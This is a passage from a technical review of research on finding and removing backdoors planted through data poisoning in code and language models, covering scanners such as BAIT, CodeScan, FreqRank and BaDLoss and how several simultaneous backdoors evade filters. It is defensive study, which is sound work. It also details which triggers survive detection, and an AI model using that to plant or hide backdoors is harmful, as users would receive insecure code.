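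This approach could in principle avoid the problem of unintended triggers, because a string that works by accident was never in the training data, so the model can't have memorised it. But it depends on the model generating its poisoned samples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to people who are obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the backdoor, and even that text wouldn't have activated it. This was a hard test, because the trigger was an attitude that people can express in countless ways, not a fixed phrase. The scanner might work better on the Pythia models, whose triggers are a thousand fixed strings. The hidden triggers are now public, so researchers could check how many the models reproduce.

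A follow-up competition in 2024 moved the task to code. NeurIPS's *CLAS 2024* describes a code-generating model with hundreds of backdoors, for which teams had to find the trigger for each given target. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which reuses the task to test AI agents, reports fewer, with five known trigger-target pairs during development and "tens" of secret ones in the final test. Both totals are higher than the ten pairs that Zhang and colleagues planted in their code models. Neither description gives the success rate of each pair, so they don't show how well the model learned them.

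The triggers had at most ten tokens and had to work across many programming requests, and the scores were again recall and REASR. The winning team combined gradient-guided search with membership inference, which estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. This is sensible because planted triggers, unlike accidental ones, were in that data. But the team's laboratory, VIPL (2025), announced only that the team's REASR was 12.1% higher than that of the second-placed team, which is possible without recovering any planted triggers.

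## Scanning code models for planted vulnerabilities

The teams in the Trojan Detection Challenge knew each backdoor's target and searched for its trigger. A defender who doesn't know the target can't do this, but can try target inversion. That suits code models, because a defender who finds that a model is far too likely to write a particular insecure line can reject the model without knowing the trigger.

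### Recovering a target from its first token

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a target inversion method for general language models. (This is a different team from the Shen and colleagues who studied BERT.) The method relies on a side effect of how language models learn. A model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, so poisoned samples teach it to link the trigger to the target and also to link each token of the target to the next.

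Suppose a backdoor makes a model output the sentence "APPLE trees grow badly in sand" when it sees a trigger. If a defender appends "APPLE" to various ordinary prompts, the backdoored model will tend to complete that sentence even without the trigger, while a clean model will continue differently each time. The defender therefore has to guess only the first token, and Llama 2, for example, has 32,000 possible tokens.

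Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower limit for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's token number t, given the target tokens before it and any training prompt. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) ÷ [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)],

where ε is the poisoning rate, m is the target's length in tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary. α is the probability that the model gives to the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the corresponding figure for ordinary answers to clean prompts. The last term is tiny, because it spreads the model's errors on clean text over the whole vocabulary. Without it, ε cancels out and the limit is simply α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, every token after the first should have a probability of at least about 78%.

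BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It adds the token to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's next-token predictions, and extends the sequence, up to 20 tokens. If the predictions are spread too widely, it drops that sequence. If several tokens have similar probabilities, it looks one step further ahead.

In one model, for example, the correct second word was "have", but its average probability over the 20 prompts was 17%, compared with 26% for "are". The most likely third word had a probability of 99% after "have" and 17% after "are", so BAIT chose "have". BAIT scores the sequence by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model as backdoored if the score is above 0.9.

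On 122 general models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, meaning that a random backdoored model had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a random clean one. Trigger inversion methods averaged 0.61, not much better than guessing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a multi-year competition in backdoor scanning, reports that BAIT got a perfect score on its first attempt in a round held after it was developed. However, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by input length.

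BAIT reports only the highest-scoring sequence, so it would identify only one target even if the model had ten. Reporting more would be easy, because the search already tries every possible first token. The poisoning rate almost cancels out of the formula, so dividing the poisoned samples among ten targets should hardly weaken the signal from each, provided that every backdoor still works and the targets begin with different tokens. Shen and colleagues concentrated on backdoors with one fixed target and didn't test this.

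### Why code is harder

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that BAIT made two kinds of mistake on code models.

The BAIT scanner raised false alarms on 19 of 27 clean models, partly because ordinary code repeats itself. After the word "month", for example, a clean model may list the months from January onwards whatever the prompt, and BAIT can't distinguish this from a planted output.

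The other problem is that programmers can write the same vulnerability in many ways. A backdoored model may produce the same insecure operation after every prompt, but with different file names and variable names. BAIT compares individual tokens, so these differences may make it stop searching. Harmless lines after the insecure ones also lower the score.

The formula's assumptions also fit code poorly. It assumes that the target appears only in poisoned samples, but insecure code often begins with a keyword that is common in clean programs, so the first token reveals much less about what should follow.

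Yan and colleagues measured this weakness by giving both BAIT and their own scanner, CodeScan, the correct first token for each of 84 poisoned models with seven billion weights.

| Result, given the correct first token | BAIT | CodeScan |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered the target | 36 | 82 |
| Produced something else | 24 | 2 |
| Gave up | 24 | 0 |

Both of CodeScan's failures involved an attack in which the model copies part of the target from the trigger. Without the trigger, the code CodeScan recovered was missing that part.

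### How CodeScan works

The defender starts by listing the kinds of vulnerability to look for. The main tests covered web pages that can run an attacker's script, connections that skip checking a server's certificate, and programs that accept connections from any network. For each kind, the defender collects 20 clean prompts, each a piece of code that stops just before the security-relevant line, which a clean model would write securely.

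CodeScan adds one token from the vocabulary to all 20 prompts and collects completions of up to 60 tokens. It needs only the text of these completions, whereas BAIT also needs the model's probabilities, which a hosted service might not provide.

CodeScan next compares the completions line by line. It parses each line into a syntax tree, which represents the line's grammatical structure, and replaces names, constants and arguments with placeholders. Two lines that open different files under different names then look the same. CodeScan clusters lines with matching trees and checks whether the completions mostly agree.

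If the largest cluster has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the second largest, CodeScan follows that cluster to the next line. Otherwise, it calculates the entropy of the clusters,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of completions in cluster i. With K clusters, entropy is highest when all are the same size, and its value is then log₂ K. If H is more than 85% of that maximum, the completions disagree too much, so CodeScan stops and saves the lines they had in common up to that point. If H is lower, it follows the two largest clusters.

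Imagine that 20 completions form clusters of 10, 8, 1 and 1. The largest isn't twice the size of the second, so CodeScan needs the entropy:

H = −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 2 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05) = 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.43 = 1.46.

The maximum for four clusters is 2, so H is 73% of it, and CodeScan follows both large clusters. Here is the same calculation for two other invented cases:

| Cluster sizes | Largest ÷ second largest | Entropy, share of maximum | What CodeScan does |
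|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4, 1, 1 | 3.5 | 63% (not needed) | Follows the largest cluster |
| 10, 8, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 73% | Follows the two largest |
| 6, 5, 5, 4 | 1.2 | 99% | Stops |

The placeholders can hide the argument that makes a line insecure, so CodeScan restores the details by taking the most common version among the completions. It then passes the result to another language model, GPT-5 mini, which checks for the kind of vulnerability the defender is looking for. This check keeps harmless repetition, such as the list of months, from causing a false alarm. If GPT-5 mini finds the vulnerability, CodeScan declares the model poisoned and stops; otherwise, it moves on to the next token.

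Yan and colleagues tested the checker on 300 samples of vulnerable code, disguised to fool either conventional analysis tools or GPT-4. When told which vulnerability to look for, GPT-5 mini recognised it in all the samples in the first group and 98% of those in the second. GPT-4 recognised 67% and 23%. But every sample was vulnerable, so this test doesn't show how often the checker would wrongly flag safe code.

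### Results on 117 models

Of the 117 models, 111 had seven billion weights and came from the CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families. The other six were larger. Among the 111, 27 were clean and 84 were poisoned. Only 42 of the poisoned models had a backdoor as defined here. The other 42 had no special trigger and had learned to write insecure code in certain ordinary contexts.

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and found the right vulnerable code in 81. Its average F1 score, which combines the accuracy of its findings with the share of poisoned models it catches, was about 0.98 out of 1. That score excludes the clean models, two of which CodeScan wrongly flagged, and including them would lower it to about 0.97. CodeScan also detected all six larger models. Scans took just under an hour on average, compared with four and a half hours for BAIT.

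Most of this accuracy seems to come from the vulnerability check. When Yan and colleagues skipped the comparison of syntax trees and had GPT-5 mini examine every set of completions, the scan still caught all the poisoned models, with three false alarms instead of two. The researchers did help this version by supplying the correct first token if it ran out of time. But the main benefit of the syntax trees may be speed, since scans without them took three times as long.

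The false alarm rate may be higher in practice. Yan and colleagues apparently scanned each clean model for one kind of vulnerability. If two false alarms in 27 scans is typical, a clean model scanned for all three kinds would have about a one-in-five chance of being wrongly flagged, and scanning for more kinds would increase that chance.

Yan and colleagues also told the checker to ignore the usual form of code that accepts connections from any network. Clean models often wrote this code because it is common in tutorials, so it was a real vulnerability but not a planted one. A defender without a clean model for comparison might not know which findings to ignore.

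The prompts probably helped as well. They came from the same published collection as the poisoned training samples, so they closely matched the situations in which the models had learned to write insecure code. A defender who collects prompts independently may not match those situations as closely.

### Models with more than one target

Each of the 84 poisoned models had a single target, but Yan and colleagues also made two CodeLlama models with three targets each.

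The first model had a separate backdoor for each of the three kinds of vulnerability. CodeScan recovered all three targets exactly, in about 3 minutes, 3.7 hours and 5.4 hours, the last fairly close to the six-hour limit used in the main tests. These times depend partly on how early the correct first token comes up, so they don't show whether the backdoors made one another harder to find.

The researchers found all three backdoors because they ran a separate scan for each kind of vulnerability. The published algorithm stops at its first finding, so a single run through the whole list would have ended after three minutes and reported only one backdoor. A defender can continue through the list after the first finding, but will still get only one finding for each kind.

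The second model linked one trigger to three differently written targets for the same kind of vulnerability. These count here as three trigger-target pairs.

| | First target | Second target | Third target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by CodeScan | Yes, after 158 seconds | Yes, after 583 seconds | No |
| Triggered prompts (of 20) with the target in the first output | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Triggered prompts (of 20) with the target in any of five outputs | 8 | 2 | 2 |

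Yan and colleagues suggest that CodeScan missed the third target because that target starts with the same token as the second, which weakened its signal. Rarity alone can't explain the miss, since the second target appeared about as rarely and CodeScan still found it. The researchers must have let the scan continue after the first finding, or they wouldn't have found the second.

These backdoors worked badly together, and may have interfered with one another in use as well. The trigger was supposed to cause insecure code every time, but the most successful target appeared in the first output for only three of 20 prompts. Three targets sharing one trigger is an unusually hard case, and it doesn't show what would happen if each target had its own trigger.

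Yan and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate in models with one target and found that CodeScan could recover the target even when the attack rarely succeeded. They gave CodeScan the correct first token, so a full scan without that token might do less well. Still, when several backdoors share a limited number of poisoned samples, the weaker ones may still be detectable.

CodeScan can find only the kinds of vulnerability on the defender's list. Adding kinds is fairly easy, and CodeScan found two added kinds in all six models that the researchers made to test this. But it would miss a backdoor like the one that Wang and colleagues planted in code summarisers, because the target isn't code. The Microsoft scanner introduced in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), which searches for memorised training samples, works without such a list.

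### Ranking repeated strings

FreqRank, from *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025), doesn't need a list of vulnerabilities either. It is designed for someone who already has some inputs containing the trigger, perhaps among a log of ordinary requests. It looks for the target first, then uses it to find the trigger.

For each input, FreqRank makes ten variants by inserting unrelated code or text. Most of the model's output should change between variants, but a planted string should keep appearing. FreqRank collects the strings that the outputs share, keeps the ten longest, and ranks them by how many outputs contain them. A developer then inspects the list.

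If the developer recognises one of the strings as malicious, FreqRank gathers all the inputs that produced it and ranks the strings those inputs share. The trigger should rank near the top, because any clean inputs that produced the malicious string by accident are unlikely to have a long string in common.

Borana and colleagues tested nine models, three each based on CodeLlama, CodeGemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They planted the backdoors in the CodeLlama and CodeGemma models through fine-tuning and in the Gemini models through the system prompt. The planted string ranked first for 69% of triggered inputs and in the top five for 98%. With three variants per input instead of ten, the top-five rate was 81%.

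They also trained versions of CodeLlama with two triggers, each in 3% of the training samples. The results were almost the same, with the planted string ranked first in 69% of cases and in the top five in 97%. The second trigger added little difficulty because both triggers had the same target, so each output still contained only one planted string to find.

Finding the triggers was a better test. When half of the inputs were clean, FreqRank needed about four inputs to find a single trigger and about eight to find both when there were two. Borana and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes less efficient as triggers are added. If the number of inputs needed grows in proportion to the number of triggers, finding ten equally common triggers would take about 40 suspicious inputs, which is still manageable. Finding a trigger that rarely appears in the log would take many more.

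Borana and colleagues tested FreqRank on one model with several different targets, from Li and colleagues' work on PLBART and CodeT5. They tested only the insertion backdoor, and FreqRank ranked the planted string first for 88% of inputs and always in the top five. They say that FreqRank may miss a backdoor that deletes a line, because it leaves no string behind. A backdoor that changes an operator might also be hard to detect, since it leaves only one or two characters. FreqRank could therefore succeed on that model and still miss several of its backdoors.

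An automated version doesn't need the developer. It treats the top-ranked string as malicious, finds a candidate trigger and inserts it into new inputs to check whether the string reappears in the outputs. If this fails for each of the top three strings, it classifies the model as clean. It has no step for finding a second backdoor after confirming the first, but a user could remove the known string from the outputs and run the ranking again.

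### Backdoors that nobody planted

Even a scanner that continued after its first finding couldn't count planted backdoors by counting its results, because clean code models also have inputs that push them towards particular wrong outputs. Chen, Sun and colleagues call these inputs natural backdoors in *Securing Code Understanding* (2026). They resemble the unintended triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge, except that clean models contain no planted targets.

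Chen and colleagues searched for natural backdoors in 44 combinations of model, task and target output. They used EliBadCode, a trigger inversion method for code models that looks for a variable or function name with the desired effect. These are the success rates of the names it found:

| Model | Task | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | Detecting defects | 62–74% |
| CodeBERT | Detecting defects | 18–57% |
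| CodeT5 | Detecting defects | 3–10% |
| CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder | Summarising code | 1–22% |
| CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder | Repairing code | 1–9% |
| StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder | Summarising code | 3–10% |

The rates for detecting defects may be high because the models' answers are easy to change. The task has only two possible answers, and the models chose the right one just 60% to 66% of the time.

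In the examples that Chen and colleagues list for summarising and searching code, every name that worked contains the target word or a close variant of it. For summaries, one goal was to make a model write "close" where it would have written "open". Names often describe what code does, so a model that pays attention to them isn't necessarily malfunctioning. Chen and colleagues accept that the boundary between a useful clue and a natural backdoor is unclear.

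They traced these effects to uneven training data. For each word in the code, they calculated how often it appeared with the target word and compared this with the average for all words. Every name they examined contained at least one word more than three standard deviations above the average. Removing that word weakened the effect much more than removing the others. Changing the training settings, such as the learning rate or the number of passes over the data, made little difference.

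Planted backdoors in the same kinds of model were stronger than natural ones. Two known attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of inputs in defect detection. By the last layer of CodeBERT, a planted trigger had also moved the internal representation of the input nearly three times as far as a natural one had. But a defender who treated strong triggers as planted and weak ones as natural would miss weak planted backdoors. At 5% poisoning, the structural triggers in the shared CodeGen adapter worked much less often than the natural triggers in UniXcoder, although the tasks were different.

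Chen and colleagues also found that natural triggers often work on other models trained on the same data, though usually less well. Testing a suspicious name on a clean model could therefore help, as with unintended triggers, but it wouldn't settle every case because some natural triggers don't transfer.

Chen and colleagues' scanner, ScanNBT, is one of the few designed to keep searching after it finds a trigger. When it stops making progress, it saves the best trigger so far, bans the words in it and starts again. EliBadCode instead keeps improving a single trigger, so its results tend to be variations on one name.

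In one defect-detection test on CodeBERT, 93% of the words in ScanNBT's triggers were distinct, compared with 21% for EliBadCode. Some of that variety is automatic, since ScanNBT can't reuse words from earlier triggers. But its triggers also had a slightly higher average success rate, 36% compared with 32%, and the search took about the same time.

This approach could help with a model that has several planted backdoors, because banning the words of one trigger would force the search towards another. Chen and colleagues tested it only on clean models. Even if it works, the number of triggers it finds won't be the number of backdoors. ScanNBT saves one trigger per round, so the total depends on how many rounds the defender runs, and two triggers with no words in common may still activate the same backdoor.

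## Finding poisoned samples when several attacks share a dataset

A scanner such as CodeScan examines a finished model. A company that trains its own model can also search the training data, delete the poisoned samples and train again. If several people have poisoned the same dataset, the company has to find nearly all of their samples, because a few poisoned samples can be enough to create a working backdoor, as Wang and colleagues found.

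### When one direction is not enough

The spectral signature method assumes that the internal vectors of poisoned samples shift in a common direction, and it deletes the samples furthest out along that direction. Le and colleagues set out the calculation. For each label, the defender averages the vectors R(x) of all the samples with that label to get a mean, R̄, and finds the direction v along which the vectors vary most around it. Each sample then gets the score

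score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²,

which is its squared distance from the mean along v.

This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, whereas real ones have hundreds. Suppose 90 clean samples scatter around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and ten samples with a red tag sit at (6, 0). The red samples make the data vary most in the horizontal direction. Each of them scores about 29, while clean samples average 1.4, so deleting the 15 highest-scoring samples removes every red sample and five clean ones.

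Now replace six of the clean samples with blue-tagged ones at (0, 5).

| Group | Samples | Score on the strongest direction | Score on both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84 | 1.3 on average | 2.5 on average |
| Red | 10 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| Blue | 6 | 1.1 | 22.5 |

The strongest direction is still almost horizontal, and the blue samples look clean along it. A defender who deletes the 24 highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times the number of poisoned ones, would remove about 14 clean samples and keep all six blue ones. Adding up the scores on both directions exposes the blue group, but each extra direction also adds ordinary variation among clean samples to the scores. Extra directions aren't always necessary. If the blue samples were at (−6, 0), one direction would catch both groups.

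For a classifier, the defender runs the calculation separately for each label, so backdoors with different target labels don't interfere with each other. A model that writes code or summaries has no short list of labels to sort by, so all its samples would normally go into one calculation, where a strong backdoor could hide a weaker one.

### Spectral signatures on code

Le and colleagues tested 28 versions of the method against nine attacks on code summarisation. Each attack added fixed, grammatical or adaptive triggers to 1%, 5% or 10% of a set of Python functions, and the target was always the same false summary. Each version of the defence took its vectors from CodeBERT or CodeT5, used between one and 50 directions, and deleted 10% or 15% of the data. Each dataset contained only one kind of trigger, so these experiments don't test mixed attacks.

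Without a defence, every attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs. The table shows the success rates after deletion and retraining, first with the settings from earlier studies and then with the best settings Le and colleagues found.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Grammatical | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
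| Adaptive | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

Le and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points over the six attacks for which they consider the usual settings suboptimal. For one of those six, the success rate was 0% either way. The average over all nine attacks is about 28 points.

A real defender would probably gain less, because Le and colleagues chose the best settings after seeing how well each one worked, and someone who doesn't know the trigger can't measure its success rate. The paper recommends a guide that takes less compute, the share of the remaining samples that are clean. This tracked the final success rate much better than the share of poisoned samples caught (a rank correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.31). But calculating it also requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so it helps researchers compare defences more than it helps a company with a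 suspect dataset.

The heavier attacks survived better because more of their poisoned samples remained after filtering. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned samples leaves 0.1% of the data poisoned if the attacker started with 1%, but leaves 1% if the attacker started with 10%, and 1% was enough for complete success in these tests. Several attackers sharing a dataset would also raise the total share of poisoned data that remains, but each backdoor would depend only on its own remaining samples.

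The right number of directions also depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average when the defence used ten or more directions and 98% when it used three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions worked slightly better, but the differences were well within the margin of error. If five attackers each poison 1% of a dataset, it isn't clear whether the defender should choose the number of directions that suits a 1% rate or a 5% rate.

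A smaller test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion weights, was less encouraging. At 1% poisoning, the fixed trigger still worked every time after filtering with either the usual or the improved settings. The improved settings lowered the success rate of the grammatical trigger from 100% to 50%, and of the adaptive trigger from 25% to 12.5%. These round fractions suggest that the test used very few triggered inputs.

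### Up to seven attacks on one set of images

Direct evidence on mixed attacks comes from image classifiers. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) planted five to seven backdoors at once in each of four datasets. Their triggers included a small patch, a single changed pixel and faint patterns over the whole image. No image had more than one trigger.

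Mixing the attacks lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point, and most of the backdoors worked. Each attack kept its full number of poisoned images when combined with the others, so this is a cleaner test of interference than the one on CodeGen adapters. Mixing raised the single-pixel trigger's success rate from 1% to 93% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it lowered the success rate of the same kind of trigger from 67% to 35%.

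In a preprint of the same paper, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) suggested that the traffic-sign model learned to attend to the pixel's corner because the patch sits there too. But the CIFAR-10 mixture also included both triggers, and the pixel did worse in that mixture, so something else must have mattered as well.

Alex and colleagues then tried eight existing defences, most of which filter the training data. On average, the attacks still succeeded 63% of the time on CIFAR-10, 75% on GTSRB and 42% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One defence reduced the average success rate to between 10% and 26%, but it also lowered accuracy by 21 to 32 percentage points.

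The results for spectral signatures on CIFAR-10 show how much of this failure was due to the mixing:

| Attack | Filtered, attack alone | Filtered, in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| Single pixel | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Random noise | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Dimple pattern | 1.9% | 99.8% |
| Stripes | 23.5% | 31.5% |
| Optimised trigger | 33.9% | 94.7% |
| Frequency pattern | 0.9% | 0.2% |

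The dimple pattern and the optimised trigger evaded detection because the dataset also contained other attacks. The patch had already evaded detection when it was the only attack. The detection method still worked well against three of the seven attacks.

Alex and colleagues explain that the method can fail when several attacks have the same target class, as in the two-dimensional illustration. It is uncertain whether that happened here. The published paper describes drawing each target at random, with repeats allowed, and seven random draws from ten classes have a 94% chance of at least one repeat. But the preprint gives every attack a different target, which would rule out shared classes as the cause. The test also used only one direction, and using ten or more, as is common for code, might have worked better.

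Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger inversion, failed more completely. It searches for the smallest change that turns any image into a given class and flags classes for which that change is unusually small. On GTSRB, it had reduced four of the attacks to below 1% when each was used alone. Against the mixture, the results were the same as with no defence. Alex and colleagues attribute this to the problem described earlier, in which no class stands out because many have backdoors. This explanation is plausible for CIFAR-10, where the attacks could cover up to seven of the ten classes, but less so for GTSRB, where they could cover at most six of 43.

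### Following each sample through training

Alex and colleagues' own defence, BaDLoss, doesn't require poisoned samples to resemble one another. It needs 250 examples that the defender knows are clean. The defender trains a model for 30% of the normal time and records each sample's loss, a measure of how wrong the model's prediction is, after every pass through the data. This gives each sample a list of losses, s. BaDLoss compares it with the lists, g, of the 50 most similar clean examples:

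anomaly score = average of ln(‖s − g‖ + ε),

where ‖s − g‖ is the distance between two lists and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The defender discards the 40% of samples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

In an invented example, a clean image has losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7 over three passes. A poisoned image with an obvious trigger might have losses of 1.5, 0.1 and 0.0, because the model learns it quickly. One with a faint trigger and a wrong label might have 2.4, 2.2 and 1.9. The poisoned images are at distances of 1.4 and 1.6 from the clean one, so BaDLoss would flag both, even though they are further from each other. An older defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning, flags only images with unusually low losses. It would miss the image with the faint trigger, and if one attack supplied all the lowest losses, it could also miss images with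 other easily learned triggers.

| Dataset | Attacks | Data poisoned | Average success, undefended | Average success with BaDLoss | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8% | 81.1% | 8.0% | 91.8%, 88.4% |
| GTSRB | 6 | 10% | 89.2% | 10.3% | 97.1%, 94.8% |
| Imagenette | 5 | 9% | 72.8% | 19.2% | 90.9%, 85.6% |
| ImageNet-1k | 5 | 0.28% | 88.6% | 15.6% | 58.0%, 54.5% |

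These averages are good, but at least one attack remained worryingly effective on every dataset. The striped trigger, which the attacker adds to images without changing their labels, still succeeded 34% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 46% on ImageNet-1k. On Imagenette, BaDLoss only reduced its success rate from 57% to 53%.

The comparison with other defences is also somewhat unfair, because BaDLoss deleted 40% of the data and the spectral signature method only 15%. When Alex and colleagues had BaDLoss delete 20% of CIFAR-10, the attacks still succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with 46% after spectral filtering. BaDLoss's advantage on that dataset may therefore come mostly from deleting more data. On GTSRB, BaDLoss was clearly better even when it deleted less. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time after it deleted 10% of the data, compared with 81% for spectral signatures. Results also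 seem to vary between runs. The paper gives average success rates of both 8.0% and 11.4% for the same CIFAR-10 settings, mainly because one attack succeeded 6% of the time in one case and 30% in the other.

Deleting so much data harms rare categories most. On GTSRB, BaDLoss discarded about a quarter of the clean images in the largest classes and more than half of those in the smallest.

Alex and colleagues tested only images, and code might be harder. An image classifier's loss depends on a single label, which most of these attackers change. In a code model, the loss for a sample usually averages over every token in a function, so a planted line might barely affect it. Large-scale pre-training may also go through the data only once, which leaves no series of losses to compare. BaDLoss would be most natural to try on code during fine-tuning, with several passes over a smaller dataset. The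 harm to rare categories could then fall on uncommon libraries or programming languages.

### Ten triggers, together or in turn

Li and colleagues tested up to ten triggers on image classifiers. In their parallel test, they poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with each trigger and trained four models on the poisoned data. The triggers succeeded 98.5% of the time on average when they shared one target class, 88% when each changed an image's label to the next class in the list, and 86% when targets were chosen at random. With a tenth as many poisoned samples, those averages fell to 83%, 38% and 66%. Relabelling to the next class is the image version of a dynamic target, which was also the harder kind to plant in Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's code models.

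A two-dimensional map of one model's internal vectors suggests that several attacks can form several groups. The poisoned samples fell into distinct clusters when the attacks used a shared target or random targets, but formed no meaningful clusters with next-class targets. That would be a problem for any filter that looks for clusters.

When Li and colleagues instead poisoned one model sequentially, training it on the ten triggers in turn, later triggers mostly overwrote earlier ones. The first trigger's success rate fell from 92% to 41% after the second trigger and to 2% after the third. Overwriting wasn't always permanent. One trigger's success rate had dropped to 45% but returned to 100% when the model learned a later trigger that may resemble it. A company that fine-tunes a backdoored model therefore can't assume that new data, even new poisoned data, will permanently remove the old backdoor.

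The paper's description of this test is confusing, because its formula keeps earlier attackers' samples in the dataset at every stage. If the model had kept training on those samples, it would be surprising for it to forget the old triggers so heavily.

In the hybrid test, Li and colleagues blended four triggers into each poisoned image, which counts as one trigger-target pair rather than four. The combination succeeded at least 90% of the time, but two of the triggers succeeded only 53% and 21% of the time on their own.

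Li and colleagues tested four ways of detecting a backdoored model and five ways of repairing one, but didn't filter the data. All the models came from the parallel test. Detection worked well when the triggers shared a target and much worse otherwise. The next table gives the most effective repair for each kind of target. Every repair used 500 clean images.

| Targets | Most effective repair | Average success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
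|---|---|---|---|
| One shared class | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 98.2%, 9.7% | 94.0%, 85.3% |
| Next class | Anti-Backdoor Model | 82.5%, 49.3% | 93.4%, 89.2% |
| Random | Neural Attention Distillation | 88.3%, 62.9% | 93.2%, 87.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that no method fully eliminated any of the ten triggers. Their figures contradict this, since pruning cut the single-pixel trigger's success rate to 0% when all the triggers shared a target. But the same pruned model still responded to another trigger 43% of the time, so their warning holds in practice. They also mention preliminary tests combining two kinds of repair, which cut success rates to 3% or less and kept accuracy above 90%. The paper doesn't break those results down by kind of target, even though shared targets were by far the easiest case.

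### Tracing a bad completion to its source

Some mixed attacks have also been tried on code, in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026). The paper's tool, CodeTracer, starts from an insecure completion reported by a company's user and searches the fine-tuning data for the files that caused the model to write it.

CodeTracer first has a general language model, GPT-4.1, describe the insecure behaviour in a structured summary and extract the relevant code. A smaller code model turns that code into a vector and does the same for each function in the training files. Each file's score is the similarity between the extracted code and the file's closest function, so an attacker can't hide a bad function by placing it in a long, harmless file. GPT-4.1 then reads the 500 highest-scoring files and decides whether each contains the unsafe behaviour described in the summary, even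 if the code looks different.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen models on 80,000 clean Python files plus, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. They tested eight attacks, each with three kinds of vulnerability. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Deleting the files it flagged reduced the attacks' success rates from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%.

The paper gives CodeTracer's false positive rate as 0.00, which is correct to two decimal places but a little misleading. In one typical case, it flagged the 20 poisoned files along with 40 clean ones, so two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Losing 40 clean files out of 80,000 hardly matters for training, but flagging them would matter if the company wanted to accuse the people who wrote them.

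Ordinary filters did badly on the same data, even with one attack at a time. Two methods that sort the model's internal vectors into clusters missed between 55% and 91% of the poisoned files for one kind of vulnerability. One is called spectral clustering, but neither is the spectral signature method. Only one file in every 4,000 was poisoned, which may have been too few to form a recognisable cluster.

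Gao and colleagues also tested CodeTracer with several attacks in one dataset. In three tests, two or three attacks jointly caused the insecure completion, and CodeTracer missed 1% to 2% of the poisoned files. In four other tests, the dataset contained four attacks but only one caused the completion. CodeTracer again missed 1% to 2% of the files responsible. Gao and colleagues conclude that it identifies the true source precisely.

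The reported figures can't establish that last point. All four attacks appear to have taught the same vulnerability, disguised in different ways, and CodeTracer is designed to detect vulnerabilities even when they are disguised, so it might well have flagged the other three attacks' files too. With 20 files per attack, that would be 60 extra files out of about 80,000, and the false positive rate would still round to 0.00. A company that only wants to clean its data would want those files flagged anyway.

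These mixtures resemble several triggers with one target, the easiest arrangement for a defender. Gao and colleagues don't report results for a mixture of different vulnerabilities. CodeTracer looks for files that match the behaviour described in a user's report, so a report about one vulnerability shouldn't lead it to files that plant another. A company with backdoors for three different vulnerabilities in its data would probably need three separate reports, and would learn of each backdoor only after a user noticed the insecure code.

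## Removing backdoors when a model holds several

The filters in the previous section need the training data. Someone with only the finished model has to repair it, usually by training it further. Most repairs target a backdoor that the defender has already found. If the model holds others, the repair may or may not affect them, and the defender can't check without knowing their triggers.

### Finding a trigger and unlearning it

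*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced EliBadCode, the trigger inversion method that Chen and colleagues later used to look for natural backdoors. EliBadCode repairs models that classify or search code, and it needs the model's weights and some clean samples.

For each possible target label, EliBadCode uses GCG, the search method from the Trojan Detection Challenge, to look for a variable or function name that makes the model choose that label. It considers only tokens that the programming language allows in a name, which for Java cuts CodeBERT's vocabulary from 50,265 tokens to 15,838. It also puts each candidate name where changes affect the model's answer least, because a planted trigger should still work there and accidental ones tend not to. If one label is much easier to force than the rest, EliBadCode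 treats it as the backdoor's target.

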